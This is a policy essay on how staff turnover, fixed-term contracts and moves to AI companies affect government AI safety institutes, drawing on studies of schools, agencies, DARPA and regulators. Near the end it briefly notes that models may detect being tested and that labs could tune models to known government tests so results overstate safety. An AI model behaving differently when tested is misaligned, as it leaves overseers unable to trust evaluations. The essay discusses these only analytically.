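The EU's AI Office hired its first technology specialists as contract staff, and EU employment rules limit this type of contract to six years at the Commission. A specialist who started at the end of 2024 will have to leave by the end of 2030, unless they pass a competition to become a permanent official or find another type of post. They would leave without resigning or being dismissed, and without any politician intervening, even if both they and their manager wanted the job to continue. A higher salary would not prevent this, but a reserved route to permanent posts would help.

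EU rules also normally restrict these jobs to citizens of member states. That excludes most British and American researchers, including many who have worked at the frontier labs. CAISI's citizenship rule similarly excludes most Europeans.

The Commission has found some expertise outside its own staff. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and EU rules provide for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. These people add to what the Office can do but are not included in its headcount, so it could lose access to them without recording any departures.

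Virkkunen's answer to Parliament did not include the number of staff who had left, and the Commission does not appear to publish a list of senior staff who have left the Office. As in Britain, engineers may leave unannounced, so the lack of reported departures is only weak evidence of good retention. Members of the European Parliament could ask how many technical contract staff left before their contracts expired, and how many of the rest the Commission has moved into permanent posts.

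## Does losing experienced staff make a public body work worse?

Treating departures as lost capability assumes that a public body works worse after its experienced staff leave. The three AI bodies are too young to show whether this is true, and CAISI's known output did not track changes in its staffing. Better evidence comes from older organisations that do other work, including schools, an agency of farm economists and an aircraft factory.

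Comparing public bodies with high and low turnover proves little, because people also leave organisations that are already failing. If a badly run laboratory publishes less each year and its scientists resign in frustration, departures and poor results will appear together in the records, although bad management caused both. A convincing study needs departures that were unrelated to the body's performance.

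### When an election replaces the staff

Brazilian mayoral elections nearly meet that condition. Mayors run most of the country's primary schools and appoint about 60% of the headmasters in them. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost an election with those where it narrowly won. The winner of a very close election is nearly a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

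A year after the election, the share of schools with a new headmaster was 28 percentage points higher where the party had changed, and the share of teachers who were new to their school was 11 points higher. Fourth graders scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on national tests, and eighth graders 0.05 lower. A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. That is small for one child, but Akhtari and colleagues estimate that it is roughly a third the size of the gains from successful reforms such as smaller classes.

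A local recession or crime wave cannot explain the result, because schools in the same places but outside the mayor's control had neither extra turnover nor lower scores. The new mayors did not deprive the schools of money either, since education's share of the budget rose for a time.

The study is less clear about whether the loss of experience caused the fall in scores. The new headmasters had 1.8 fewer years in the role on average, and fewer of the teachers had degrees, so pupils had staff who were less qualified as well as unfamiliar. But weaker qualifications accounted for only part of the fall. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer teachers' meetings and less collaboration, which suggests that the changes had disrupted working routines. Many of the teachers who left seem to have moved to other schools rather than out of public employment, so a national count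 of retained teachers would have shown little change while their old schools got worse.

The finding may not hold in other countries. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian estimates, then applied the same method to Chile and found no effect on test scores. Toral's *Turnover* suggests that harm can begin before any newcomer arrives. In Brazilian municipalities where the mayor had narrowly lost, the defeated mayors dismissed temporary employees, and health services declined before the winners took office.

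### A research agency that lost half its staff

The Economic Research Service (ERS) is a closer match for an AI institute, since it employs researchers to inform government decisions. It belongs to the US Department of Agriculture and studies farm income, food security and the rural economy. In June 2019 the department told most ERS staff to move from Washington to the Kansas City region or leave, and gave them about four months to decide. An estimated 121 permanent staff left the service in the fiscal year that ended that September, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress.

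| | September 2018 | Low point | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time staff | 273 | About 150 (July 2020) | 246 |
| Economists | 165 | 131 or fewer | 168 |
| Staff with two years' service or less | 16% | Not given | 66% |

The number of research reports and journal articles from a USDA agency that moved to Kansas City fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020, according to Government Executive's *Although USDA Agencies that Relocated to Kansas City Have Recovered from Staff* (2023). The agency's regular outlook reports on farm markets held steady because the law requires them and managers prioritized them. An AI institute that lost staff in a similar way might also keep running the tests that ministers expect and drop exploratory research, and outsiders would be slow to notice.

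The Economic Research Service's output of research reports had returned to its earlier level by fiscal 2021, two years after the move. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* counts 78 reports in fiscal 2023, more than before the move. The agency's own *ERS Annual Report FY 2022* gives 161 for fiscal 2022, but that total includes newsletters and magazine features.

These figures show the effect of losing workers more clearly than the effect of losing experience. Headcount fell by about 45% between September 2018 and July 2020, and output fell by about 50%, so the smaller staff could explain most of the drop in output. Output recovered with headcount in 2021, even though two-thirds of the staff had served two years or less, which suggests that experience did not greatly affect the number of reports. AISI's technical staff in June 2026 were about as new as the ERS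 staff of 2021.

The number of reports is a crude measure, however, because it does not show whether the new economists asked worse questions or made more mistakes. Research also takes a long time to publish, so some of the articles that appeared in 2020 and 2021 were probably the work of people who had already left, and the true drop may have been deeper or longer. GAO had no similar agency that stayed in Washington to compare with ERS. The pandemic also began six months after the move, and it may even have helped the recovery, because the spread of remote work made recruiting easier.

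Some losses don't appear in the totals. The agency shelved a two-year project on honeybees and other pollinators because the entire team left rather than move to Kansas City, ClickOnDetroit reported. The agency still had plenty of economists among its 150 people, but none who could finish the project.

At the same time, the department also moved the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants. An estimated 157 of its permanent staff left in fiscal 2019. The median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, then fell the following year to the shortest in at least six years. By the end of that year, 79% of the staff had two years' service or less. Officials told GAO that rules and procedures also affect processing times, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the new staff. Still, inexperienced people could clearly run an established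 grant process. Processing times don't show whether they chose equally good projects.

GAO recommended that both agencies write succession plans, which set out who could take over important work when someone leaves. In March 2025, GAO still listed those recommendations as open.

The federal job cuts of 2025 reached far more agencies, including NIST, but their effects will be harder to interpret because the departures coincided with hiring freezes, cancelled programmes and new political instructions. If an agency published less in 2026, researchers will need to separate work that ended because staff had left from work that officials stopped, as they reportedly did with CAISI's reports.

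### Turnover that helps

Some departures help a public body, because weak performers leave, newcomers bring ideas, and managers stop spending money to keep people who add little. These gains may outweigh the disruption when turnover is low but not when it is high. Performance would then rise with turnover up to a point and fall beyond it, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that annual turnover of t per cent changes an organisation's performance score by 0.4t − 0.02t² points. Compared with no turnover, the score would be two points higher at 10% turnover, the same at 20%, and six points lower at 30%. A manager would then have no reason to worry about turnover rising from 5% to 10%, but good reason to worry about a rise from 20% to 30%.

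Meier and Hicklin (2008), in *Employee turnover and organizational performance*, looked for this pattern in nine years of data from several hundred Texas school districts. On the districts' main goal, higher turnover went with worse performance throughout. The upside-down U appeared only for a secondary, more difficult goal. *Optimal Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance in Public and Nonprofit Organizations* (An, 2018) recounts Meier and Hicklin's argument that new teachers' ideas would add little to preparation for standard state exams but could help more with the harder college entrance exams.

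The Texas study shows only a correlation, though its reasoning is attractive for AI testing, which is difficult and changes constantly. Without anything like Brazil's close elections, the study cannot rule out other causes. A growing suburb, for example, might hire many new teachers and also attract families whose children do well on entrance exams. According to An, the study's explanation also fails in English retail stores. Research there found that sales rose and then fell as more part-time staff left, even though their work is not the most difficult in the shop. Sales fell steadily as more full-time staff left.

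Who leaves seems to matter more than how many leave. Using Florida data from 2012 to 2014, An distinguished teachers who chose to leave from those whose employers removed them. Moderate rates of removal were associated with better student results, and high rates with worse ones. People who resign tend to be good performers because they have other offers, An argued, so their departures should do more harm. On that view, an institute should not welcome the resignations of researchers whom Anthropic or Resolution would hire. Moon's (2017) study of US federal agencies, which An also discusses, conflicts with this view because it linked low levels of voluntary turnover with better progress towards agencies' goals.

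Even where turnover has benefits, it may do more harm than good. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* estimates the harm and the benefit separately for two retail firms. Turnover had some benefit in one firm and none in the other, and the harm was greater in both. An also cites combined analyses of many earlier studies, which found that turnover usually goes with worse performance.

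The best causal evidence that turnover can help comes from Indonesia, though it concerns new leaders more than new staff. *It Takes a Village Election* (Bazzi, Hilmy and colleagues, 2026) used close elections much as Akhtari and colleagues did in Brazil. Village officials who served a newly elected leader had fewer ties to past and present officeholders and dealt more with residents. Local services improved, according to both government data and surveys of residents. The problem in these villages had been entrenched elites, and part of their experience was knowing whom to favour. Turnover at an AI institute might bring a similar benefit if its senior staff had grown too close to the companies they test, but no public evidence suggests this has happened at AISI or CAISI.

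### What job changes cost in Britain

In January 2019 the Institute for Government's *Moving on* estimated that excessive staff turnover cost the British government up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. Britain had more than 400,000 civil servants at the time, so this came to less than £185 each. At that rate, a body of 100 people would lose under £18,500 a year, less than a third of AISI's lowest technical salary.

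An average across the whole civil service is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a scarce AI researcher. But even for the civil service, the case against rapid turnover rests mainly on indirect costs, which the Institute for Government believes are higher than the direct ones. Its best-known example is Universal Credit, a programme to merge several welfare benefits into one payment. The Institute thinks frequent changes of leadership contributed to the programme's problems. But the programme had many other difficulties, and one case cannot show how much better it would have gone if its leaders had stayed.

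Most of this turnover is moves within government, which harm productivity and institutional memory, according to the Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service*. The pay system is partly to blame. Jeremy Heywood, then head of the civil service, acknowledged that it gave officials a reason to change jobs quickly to get a raise, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*. As with the Brazilian teachers, the people who move still work for the state, but their old teams lose what they knew about the work.

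### How quickly an organisation forgets

Economists and management researchers use the term organisational forgetting for the decay of what an organisation has learned from doing its work. It happens when people leave, but also when those who stay get out of practice, records go missing or the work itself changes. The usual model treats experience as a stock that shrinks a little each month and grows with new work:

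experience this month = λ × experience last month + this month's work

The retention parameter, λ, is the share of experience that an organisation keeps from one month to the next, so a λ of 1 means it loses none.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated the parameter in 1990 from the records of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. A yard with more usable experience should need fewer hours of labour per ship, so they could work out from those hours how much past experience still counted. Their estimate was about 0.75 a month. In 2000, Lanier Benkard applied a similar method to the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner whose labour costs had risen after the company cut production. His estimate was about 0.96 a month, which means much slower forgetting.

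The gap between those two numbers is very large over a year. The table starts with 100 units of experience and assumes that all work stops.

| Months without work | Experience left if λ = 0.96 | Experience left if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 88 | 42 |
| 6 | 78 | 18 |
| 12 | 61 | 3 |

If each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed for a task by 20%, a common figure in manufacturing, the organisation with the higher retention rate would need about 17% more labour after a year's pause than before it. The other would need about three times as much as before, and would be hardly better than a beginner.

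The shipyard estimate is probably too low. Peter Thompson studied the Liberty ships again in 2007 with better records and found that the yards lost only around 4% to 6% of their experience a month, which is close to Benkard's result for aircraft. A monthly retention rate of about 0.95 therefore seems a better starting point than 0.75, at least for building ships and planes.

Neither case shows that departures caused most of the forgetting. Argote and her colleagues did not find that labour turnover explained it in the shipyards, possibly because managers had divided the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. Benkard thought layoffs and turnover were a likely cause at Lockheed, but his data recorded the labour that went into each plane, not which workers had left. In this model, a body can also lose experience without losing staff. If it retains 96% of its stock of experience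 each month, it needs four units of work a month to keep the stock at 100. If it does only two, the stock will eventually fall to 50 even if all its staff stay. An AI institute that loses access to new models could decline in this way even with a staff retention rate of 100%.

### What carries over to an AI institute

AI changes much faster than farm economics or aircraft assembly. Each departure therefore matters less, because much of what the leaver knew would soon have been out of date, but a slow recovery does more harm.

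Retaining staff adds less to a public body's stock of knowledge when that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Suppose a body loses 1.5% of its knowledge each month, or about 17% a year, because people leave. In a slow field, where another 0.5% goes out of date each month, halving the loss from departures would eventually raise the stock by about 60%. In a fast field, where 5% goes out of date each month, the same change would raise it by only about 12%. A body in the fast field gains more from learning quickly than from keeping everyone, and recruits who have just worked on the newest models may bring in more knowledge than leavers take away.

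The calculation assumes that all knowledge goes out of date at the same rate, which is surely wrong. The tricks that get past one model's safeguards may be useless against its successor, but knowing how to design a fair test, or when to distrust a surprisingly good result, should stay useful for years. Senior researchers probably have more of this lasting knowledge, so losing them would do more harm than the fast-field figure implies, though no one has measured how much more.

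Compared with ERS, an AI institute looks most vulnerable on recovery time. ERS needed about two years to restore its research output, and its research questions changed little in that time. If Lionel Tarassenko's estimate of three generations of frontier models in 12 months is right, an AI institute that took two years to recover would miss about six generations. ERS could also draw on a large supply of economists and offer remote work. CAISI has fewer candidates because of its rules on citizenship and office work, and AISI has fewer because of its lower pay. If either had to hire weaker replacements, it would resemble the Brazilian schools more than ERS.

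ERS as a whole was also several times larger than CAISI, so the pollinator group is a better comparison for one of CAISI's teams of perhaps five people. When everyone in a group that small leaves, the work may stop, and an average effect from hundreds of schools can't predict how often that will happen.

The assumption that departures do harm seems sound when whole teams leave suddenly. It is much weaker for ordinary turnover of 10% or 15% a year, because none of these studies tests that among government scientists and some bodies work well with planned short stays. Five resignations might do an institute little damage if they were spread over a year and across several teams, with time to hand over the work. If all five came from its cyber team in one month, the institute could be unable to test the next model's hacking abilities, though its separation rate would rise by the same amount.

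## Can a body stay capable when its experts stay only a few years?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, deliberately turns over about a quarter of its programme managers every year. It would look weak if judged by tenure and turnover, but it helped to create the internet and stealth aircraft, and the US government has copied its design for energy and intelligence research. If DARPA deserves its reputation, some technical bodies can do excellent work without keeping their experts for long.

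### Why DARPA limits its managers' terms

DARPA has a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers, and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Each manager proposes a programme, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, chooses university and company teams to do the work, and ends the funding if it fails. The managers do no laboratory work themselves. Their appointments now last two years and can be extended to four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. A 1998 law lets the agency hire scientists from outside government for up to six years, at higher pay and without the usual civil service procedures.

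In an account of its own methods, DARPA (2016) called rotating its managers every few years probably the most important reason for its continuing innovation. Managers hurry because their end dates are printed on their identity badges. Newcomers bring current knowledge, and people who are not building a government career have less reason to avoid risk. A former manager wrote for the Computing Community Consortium (2021) that managers also have no time to build empires.

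Fixed terms also make hiring mistakes easier to correct. One DARPA office director said that about 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing" but that nobody can tell in advance which ones. The others leave when their terms end, so no one has to dismiss them.

DARPA argues that long-serving experts can do harm because they may cite an old failure as proof that something is impossible, even after the technology has changed. Stealth aircraft, for example, became practical only with new radar-absorbing materials and computers that could stabilise awkwardly shaped planes. An AI tester who found in 2024 that models could not carry out a certain kind of cyberattack might likewise be slow to check again.

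Fixed terms also change what the staffing figures mean, because two bodies with the same turnover can differ in how long their staff have served. If 100 people serve staggered four-year terms, 25 leave each year on dates that managers know well ahead, mean tenure is two years, and nobody has served more than four. If 25 a year left at random instead, mean tenure would be four years, and about 14% of the staff would have served more than eight.

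### Who remembers when the managers leave

DARPA does keep experienced people, mostly in jobs that get less attention. The deputy head of its contracts office wanted staff with long experience and said, "This is not a training ground." Technical support contractors often work across several programmes and offices, according to DARPA's *Government contractors*. One of these firms, SPA, announced a five-year, $151 million contract to support a single DARPA office, and said it had worked for the agency for more than 17 years. The contract costs about $30 million a year, three times CAISI's annual appropriation. SPA's employees may have changed over that time, but the firm has had a commercial reason to keep its knowledge of the agency. DARPA does not let a company be both a support contractor and a research performer, because the company could then help judge its own work.

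Procedures also preserve some institutional memory. Since the 1970s, people proposing a DARPA programme have had to answer a standard set of questions named after George Heilmeier, a former director. The questions cover what the proposer wants to do, how it is done today, what is new, who would care, what it would cost and how to check progress. Applicants for a manager's job submit a proposal in the same form. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019) reports that new managers take over existing programmes and decide for themselves whether to continue them. Promising work can lead to a follow-on programme, so a line of research may last much longer than any manager stays.

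Unwritten working habits can also survive a change of director. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* examines DARPA's microelectronics office before and after a new agency director arrived in 2001. The managers kept their informal ways of working but used them in different situations.

The best evidence on handovers comes from ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA. Its programme directors normally serve three years, and 70% of the projects examined in the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* had at least one change of director. Those projects were no more likely than the others to end early or miss their milestones, and they were more likely to file a patent application. The patent result could reflect project length, since longer projects had more time both to change directors and to file. The analysis adjusted for planned length, but many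 projects ran over. The finding on milestones is more useful, though ARPA-E's own directors awarded the milestone ratings.

### The case against copying DARPA

DARPA's account of its success is partly promotional, and there is no version of DARPA with permanent managers to compare it with. Its money, its freedom from ordinary rules and its military customers might explain its record as well as its managers' short tenures do. The Congressional Research Service reported a concern that high turnover leads managers to repeat earlier work because nobody remembers it. Departing managers also help choose their successors, which can keep recruitment within the same circle of researchers, so new managers may not bring new ideas.

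GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) found that DARPA had tracked the results of completed programmes so inconsistently that auditors could not say how many of 150 had led to technology that the military or industry took up. In ten programmes that GAO studied closely, one of the two most important factors in success was a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Continuity therefore mattered even at DARPA, but in the research area rather than the manager. GAO also wanted managers to have more training in passing technology on, but the Defense Department refused, preferring tailored training that would fit into a short tenure.

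Short terms have worked badly elsewhere in the same department. Managers of major weapons programmes stayed an average of 17 months by 2008, less than half the time it took to develop a weapon, according to Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023). Officials and Congress had been trying to lengthen those postings since the 1950s. The same article contrasts these managers with the nuclear reactor programme's 20 division heads, who averaged 20 years of technical experience. Tolerance for failure probably matters here, since DARPA expects many of its programmes to fail and a reactor must not. An AI institute does both kinds of work, because it can tolerate failed exploratory research but not a test that misses a dangerous capability.

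A larger difference between DARPA and the AI institutes is who does the technical work. When a DARPA manager leaves, the scientists who did the research are still at their universities and companies, whereas the people who leave AISI and CAISI are often the ones who did the work. AISI could probably rotate the managers of its research grants much as DARPA does, but rotating the designers of its cyber tests would be riskier.

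### Technology units with fixed terms

Other parts of the US government have adopted DARPA's short terms without the rest of its design. The US Digital Service, which President Obama created in 2014 after the failed launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website, hired engineers for up to four years. President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service in January 2025. The next month, 21 of its staff resigned together in protest at the administration's cuts, a loss the agency could not have planned for by scheduling when people's terms would end.

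18F, a technology consultancy inside the General Services Administration, also began in 2014. It usually hired people for two years, with a possible extension to four, though one of its last employees wrote of working there for more than seven. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other federal bodies by its tenth anniversary, and describes critical audits of its early years. It was perhaps best known for helping the tax authority build a free filing website, according to *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025).

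In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) called 18F "non-critical" and closed it, removing around 90 people, according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). The staff lost access to their systems at once, according to their statement, republished in Willison's *18f.org*, so they had no chance to hand over their work. Cloud.gov, a hosting service for federal agencies that 18F set up, survived because it had become an independent service, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOGE shuts down General Services Administration technology consulting unit*. 18F had operated with short staff terms for 11 years, and it ended because the GSA removed everyone on the same night.

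The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, is a much bigger experiment. It aimed to hire 1,000 people for two-year terms in its first intake (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025), at salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 (MeriTalk, *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent*). Agencies received the first lists of candidates in March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026), and the programme had hired about 200 people by 27 May (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). That is a fifth of the target, but earlier schemes were small. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the previous administration's AI Talent Surge at about 250 hires in a year and the last intake of the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, at 70. The Tech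 Force's recruits had only just started work in May, so it is too early to judge their results.

Two years is short for technical work. If a recruit needs six months to become useful and spends the last three months handing over, a two-year term leaves 15 fully productive months (63%), while a four-year term leaves 39 (81%). People who join together also leave together, so the 200 recruits of spring 2026 could all leave in spring 2028. DARPA avoids this by hiring continuously. AISI may not avoid it, because many of its senior temporary appointments are due to end at around the same time in 2027.

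According to the Office of Personnel Management, its director, Scott Kupor, expects many Tech Force recruits to leave for private companies after two years, but he also complains of the government's "heavy reliance on contractors" and wants talent to stay in government for the long term. Both can happen only if agencies offer some recruits permanent jobs before their terms end.

### The expertise needed to use other people's expertise

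A government could respond to short stays by keeping very few experts and relying on universities, contractors and the labs. Research on companies suggests a limit to how well this can work. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. The paper cited earlier research in which companies that did their own research and development made better use of information from elsewhere. On this view, a company's research leads to its own discoveries and also helps it understand discoveries made elsewhere.

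The theory also explains why a gap in expertise can last. An organisation that has dropped out of a fast-moving field may not notice the discoveries that should bring it back in. Cohen and Levinthal tested their ideas on research spending by American manufacturers, but the problem seems worse for governments. A company that misjudges outside research eventually loses sales. A government institute has no sales or profits to show its mistakes, so if it misreads a lab's safety report, it may not find out until something goes wrong.

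A permanent core would therefore need to do enough testing itself to tell whether a contractor's result is plausible and to notice when a lab's new method makes an old test useless. It would also need to recruit. Windham thinks DARPA's informal hiring works because the people doing it are technically trained and know the research community. If the last person who can judge a cyber expert leaves, the body will struggle to choose a good replacement, however much it can pay.

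The size of such a core depends on how many separate skills the body has to protect. CAISI has six teams. Suppose each specialist has a 15% chance of leaving in any year and nobody can train a replacement within that year. If one person in each team can run its main tests unaided, the chance that at least one team loses that ability during the year is 62%. With two people in each team the chance is 13%, and with three it is 2%. The true risk is higher because colleagues sometimes leave together. Three in each team would make 18 people, more than half of CAISI's estimated 30 technical staff, so a small institute with many specialities can't rotate most of its experts as DARPA does.

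### What leavers can hand over

Expertise built into software is the easiest kind to keep. Inspect, AISI's free testing package, separates a test into a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a method of scoring those answers. A new employee can run an old test on a new model without knowing who wrote the test, and can read the saved logs to see how earlier models answered each question. People outside AISI use Inspect and can repair it, so if AISI lost its whole software team, it could probably hire someone who already knew the tool.

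The tests don't last as well. Once every new model answers a set of questions correctly, those questions no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and someone has to write harder ones. Written methods help the person doing this if they record why the designers made their choices and which approaches failed. For example, the result of a test of whether AI helps novices do something harmful depends on whom the researchers recruited, how long they gave them and what counted as success. A successor who has only the final score can't tell whether a higher score next year means a more dangerous model or more able volunteers.

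Even good records leave questions that only their writers can answer. DARPA keeps an archive of past programmes, but warns in *Our Research* that the managers and support teams have usually moved on and may not be available to explain their work. An institute could reduce this problem by overlapping an expert's last months with the successor's first, so that they run at least one real test together. This means paying two salaries during the overlap, and it is impossible when an expert resigns suddenly or is dismissed as 18F's staff were.

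Research judgement passes on slowly, if at all, and newcomers learn it mainly by working on difficult cases beside someone who has it.

Experts cannot pass their security clearances on to their successors, who have to go through their own vetting, which often takes months. DARPA tells of a candidate who visited on a Wednesday and had a clearance, a badge and an office by the following Monday, but it tells the story because such speed is exceptional. Until they are cleared, new experts cannot see the classified intelligence that might show which tests matter most.

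Experts who leave can hand over their contacts only in part. They can introduce a successor to the right people at a lab, and an agreement with the lab may stay in force. But an engineer there may be more open about a model's faults with a tester who has kept confidences before. The successor has to earn that trust, and the engineer may have changed jobs too.

### How quickly AI expertise goes out of date

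Ken Gabriel, then DARPA's acting director, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should refresh its cyber workforce every few years, according to ExecutiveGov. The argument looks at least as strong for AI. Geoffrey Irving announced his departure from AISI almost two and a half years after leaving Google DeepMind. Lionel Tarassenko puts the pace at three generations of frontier models a year, which would mean about seven generations appeared in that time. That rate may be too high for the earlier part of the period, but Irving's first-hand knowledge of training models inside a lab must have lost much of its value.

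People can replace outdated knowledge without changing jobs. A tester who works on every new model learns about each one and can compare it with the last. But a government researcher has few ways to update inside knowledge of a lab's training methods, because labs keep much of it secret. This suggests short terms for people who come straight from the labs and longer ones for those who design tests and interpret results.

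### AI systems as substitutes for staff

AI agents can now write the code for a test, run it many times and summarise the results. They can also make departures less disruptive. A newcomer can ask an AI system to search years of old code, logs and meeting notes, and get an answer in minutes that once required a phone call to a former colleague. The system can only find what somebody recorded, but staff may record more if they know AI will read it.

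Whether AI reduces the need for experts depends on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose a test takes 40 hours of staff time, with 30 to build and run it and 10 to decide what the results mean. If AI cuts the 30 hours to three, the same staff can do about three times as many tests, and they would spend more than three-quarters of their time on judgement, up from a quarter. An institute with a fixed number of tests to run could manage with about a third of the staff, but each person who left would then take about three times as much of its capacity with them.

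Hiring in 2026 suggests that employers still find judgement scarce. Anthropic has raised its top London salary for alignment researchers, even though they have some of the world's best AI systems to help them. AISI offered well above its usual technical pay for a chief research officer. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic also had far more money to spend and salaries can be slow to respond to new technology. But employers who expected AI to replace senior researchers soon would have little reason to pay them more.

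Junior staff are in a weaker position, which is a difficulty for the Tech Force because it emphasizes people early in their careers. Many researchers learn to judge tests by building and running them. If an institute hands all of that work to AI and stops hiring juniors, it may save money for several years but then have nobody ready to succeed its senior staff.

Unlike most employers, a testing body that uses the most capable AI systems has to get them from the companies it is supposed to check, so it would be using one of a lab's models to help judge the next. Test results are already in doubt when a model can detect that it is being tested, and using a model to help write or mark the tests raises similar doubts. The institute could use a competitor's model, or run an open one on its own computers and accept somewhat weaker results. Either way, it would need people who could tell when the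 AI assistant was wrong.

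## What does the state lose and gain when officials join AI companies?

An expert who leaves a government testing team for an AI company stops working for the state but may still be useful to it. The expert may also have been lenient with the company beforehand in the hope of a job there, a harm that staffing figures don't capture. Economists have studied both effects in other fields, but nobody appears to have studied either at an AI institute.

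### What former officials can pass back

A government tester who joins a company after two years at AISI brings practice in weighing several kinds of evidence about a model and in writing up the result so that a minister can use it. If the company's own tests improve, the public gets some return on what AISI spent on training.

An official who leaves can also become a contact inside the company. AISI says its Model Transparency team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab is probably more likely to act on a warning from the institute if the person who reads it used to write such warnings.

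DSIT seems to have hoped to gain from at least one such move. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's external affairs team in March 2025. DSIT told her to avoid contact with the UK government for three months, and not to lobby it for a year on policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular. But it expressly allowed her to share Anthropic's research and to work on the company's new agreement with the government. In practice, sharing research may be hard to separate from lobbying, since someone who explains a company's research to officials can also influence them.

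The best evidence that knowledge flows back comes from patents, whose citations of earlier patents roughly show who learned from whom. In *Gone but not forgotten* (2006), Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale studied inventors who had moved. Their patents drew about 50% more citations from the place they had left than if they had never lived there. The economists attribute this to friendships and working relationships that outlasted the move.

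That study measured places, while Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf's *Should auld acquaintance be forgot?* (2010) looked at employers by tracing moves between semiconductor firms. A firm became more likely to cite another's patents after losing staff to it. The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart, probably because nearby firms had other ways to learn about each other's work.

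Both studies measured patents rather than government work. Patents are public, so an engineer who hears about a former colleague's invention can look it up. AI labs keep their training methods secret, and an employee who described them to old friends at AISI would probably break a contract. Former officials are therefore more likely to share general advice, such as which research is worth following or whom to ask about a problem. If a whole team leaves together, as most of AISI's alignment researchers may have done, they also have fewer former colleagues left in government to advise.

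A government tester who joins an AI lab also takes along knowledge of how the government's tests work and which weaknesses they tend to miss. A confidentiality rule can stop the tester from handing over the questions, but the tester will still remember what they were about. Even an honest employee might improve a model mainly on the problems they remember, and the model's results on the government's tests would then overstate its safety.

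### Does the next job affect this one?

Officials who expect to move to industry may go easy on a possible employer to win its favour, which economists call rent seeking. Under the rival human capital hypothesis, they may work harder, because a tough and skilful record gets them hired.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested both hypotheses in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness partly by the share of losses the commission recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the case named the chief executive. On the whole, lawyers who went on to private law firms had been tougher than their colleagues, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. The researchers also found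 some signs that lawyers based in Washington had been more lenient.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners, by contrast, granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that looked like possible employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

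David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a large collection of American regulators' CVs in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014). More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was booming and when enforcement in their state was intense. The link with enforcement is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators earned jobs by going easy on banks. The researchers preferred an explanation they called regulatory schooling, in which banks pay for people who understand complicated rules. The drawback is that this gives regulators a reason to keep the rules complicated. The CVs also showed that people, especially the better educated, were spending less time in regulation than they used to.

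Much of the disagreement between these studies probably arises because the officials' next employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the commission needs people who can win in court, and a lawyer can prove that ability only by fighting hard cases. A firm that files patent applications wants them granted. Visibility also matters, because several people work on a fraud case and journalists may follow it, whereas a patent examiner decides many applications and outsiders seldom look at any one of them. The banking study measured flows of workers across whole states, so it could easily have missed an individual examiner who favoured a particular bank.

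### What this implies for AI testers

AI labs are natural next employers for the AI Safety Institute's technical staff. The institute's advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* described its researchers and engineers as people "who would typically work at frontier AI labs". No one has studied such staff directly, so any claim about how the prospect of a lab job affects their work is inferred from other professions.

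Some of their work resembles the fraud lawyers'. A tester who finds a new way past a model's safeguards has done difficult work that labs pay people to do, and gains nothing by holding back. I expect career ambition to improve this kind of testing.

Interpreting the results looks more like examining patents. Suppose a model completes seven of the ten steps in a simulated cyberattack. A tester could report that the model failed to complete the attack, or that it completed most of the steps and might manage the rest with more time. Both statements are true, but a company about to release the model would much prefer the first, and few people outside the team would know that the tester could have reported the second.

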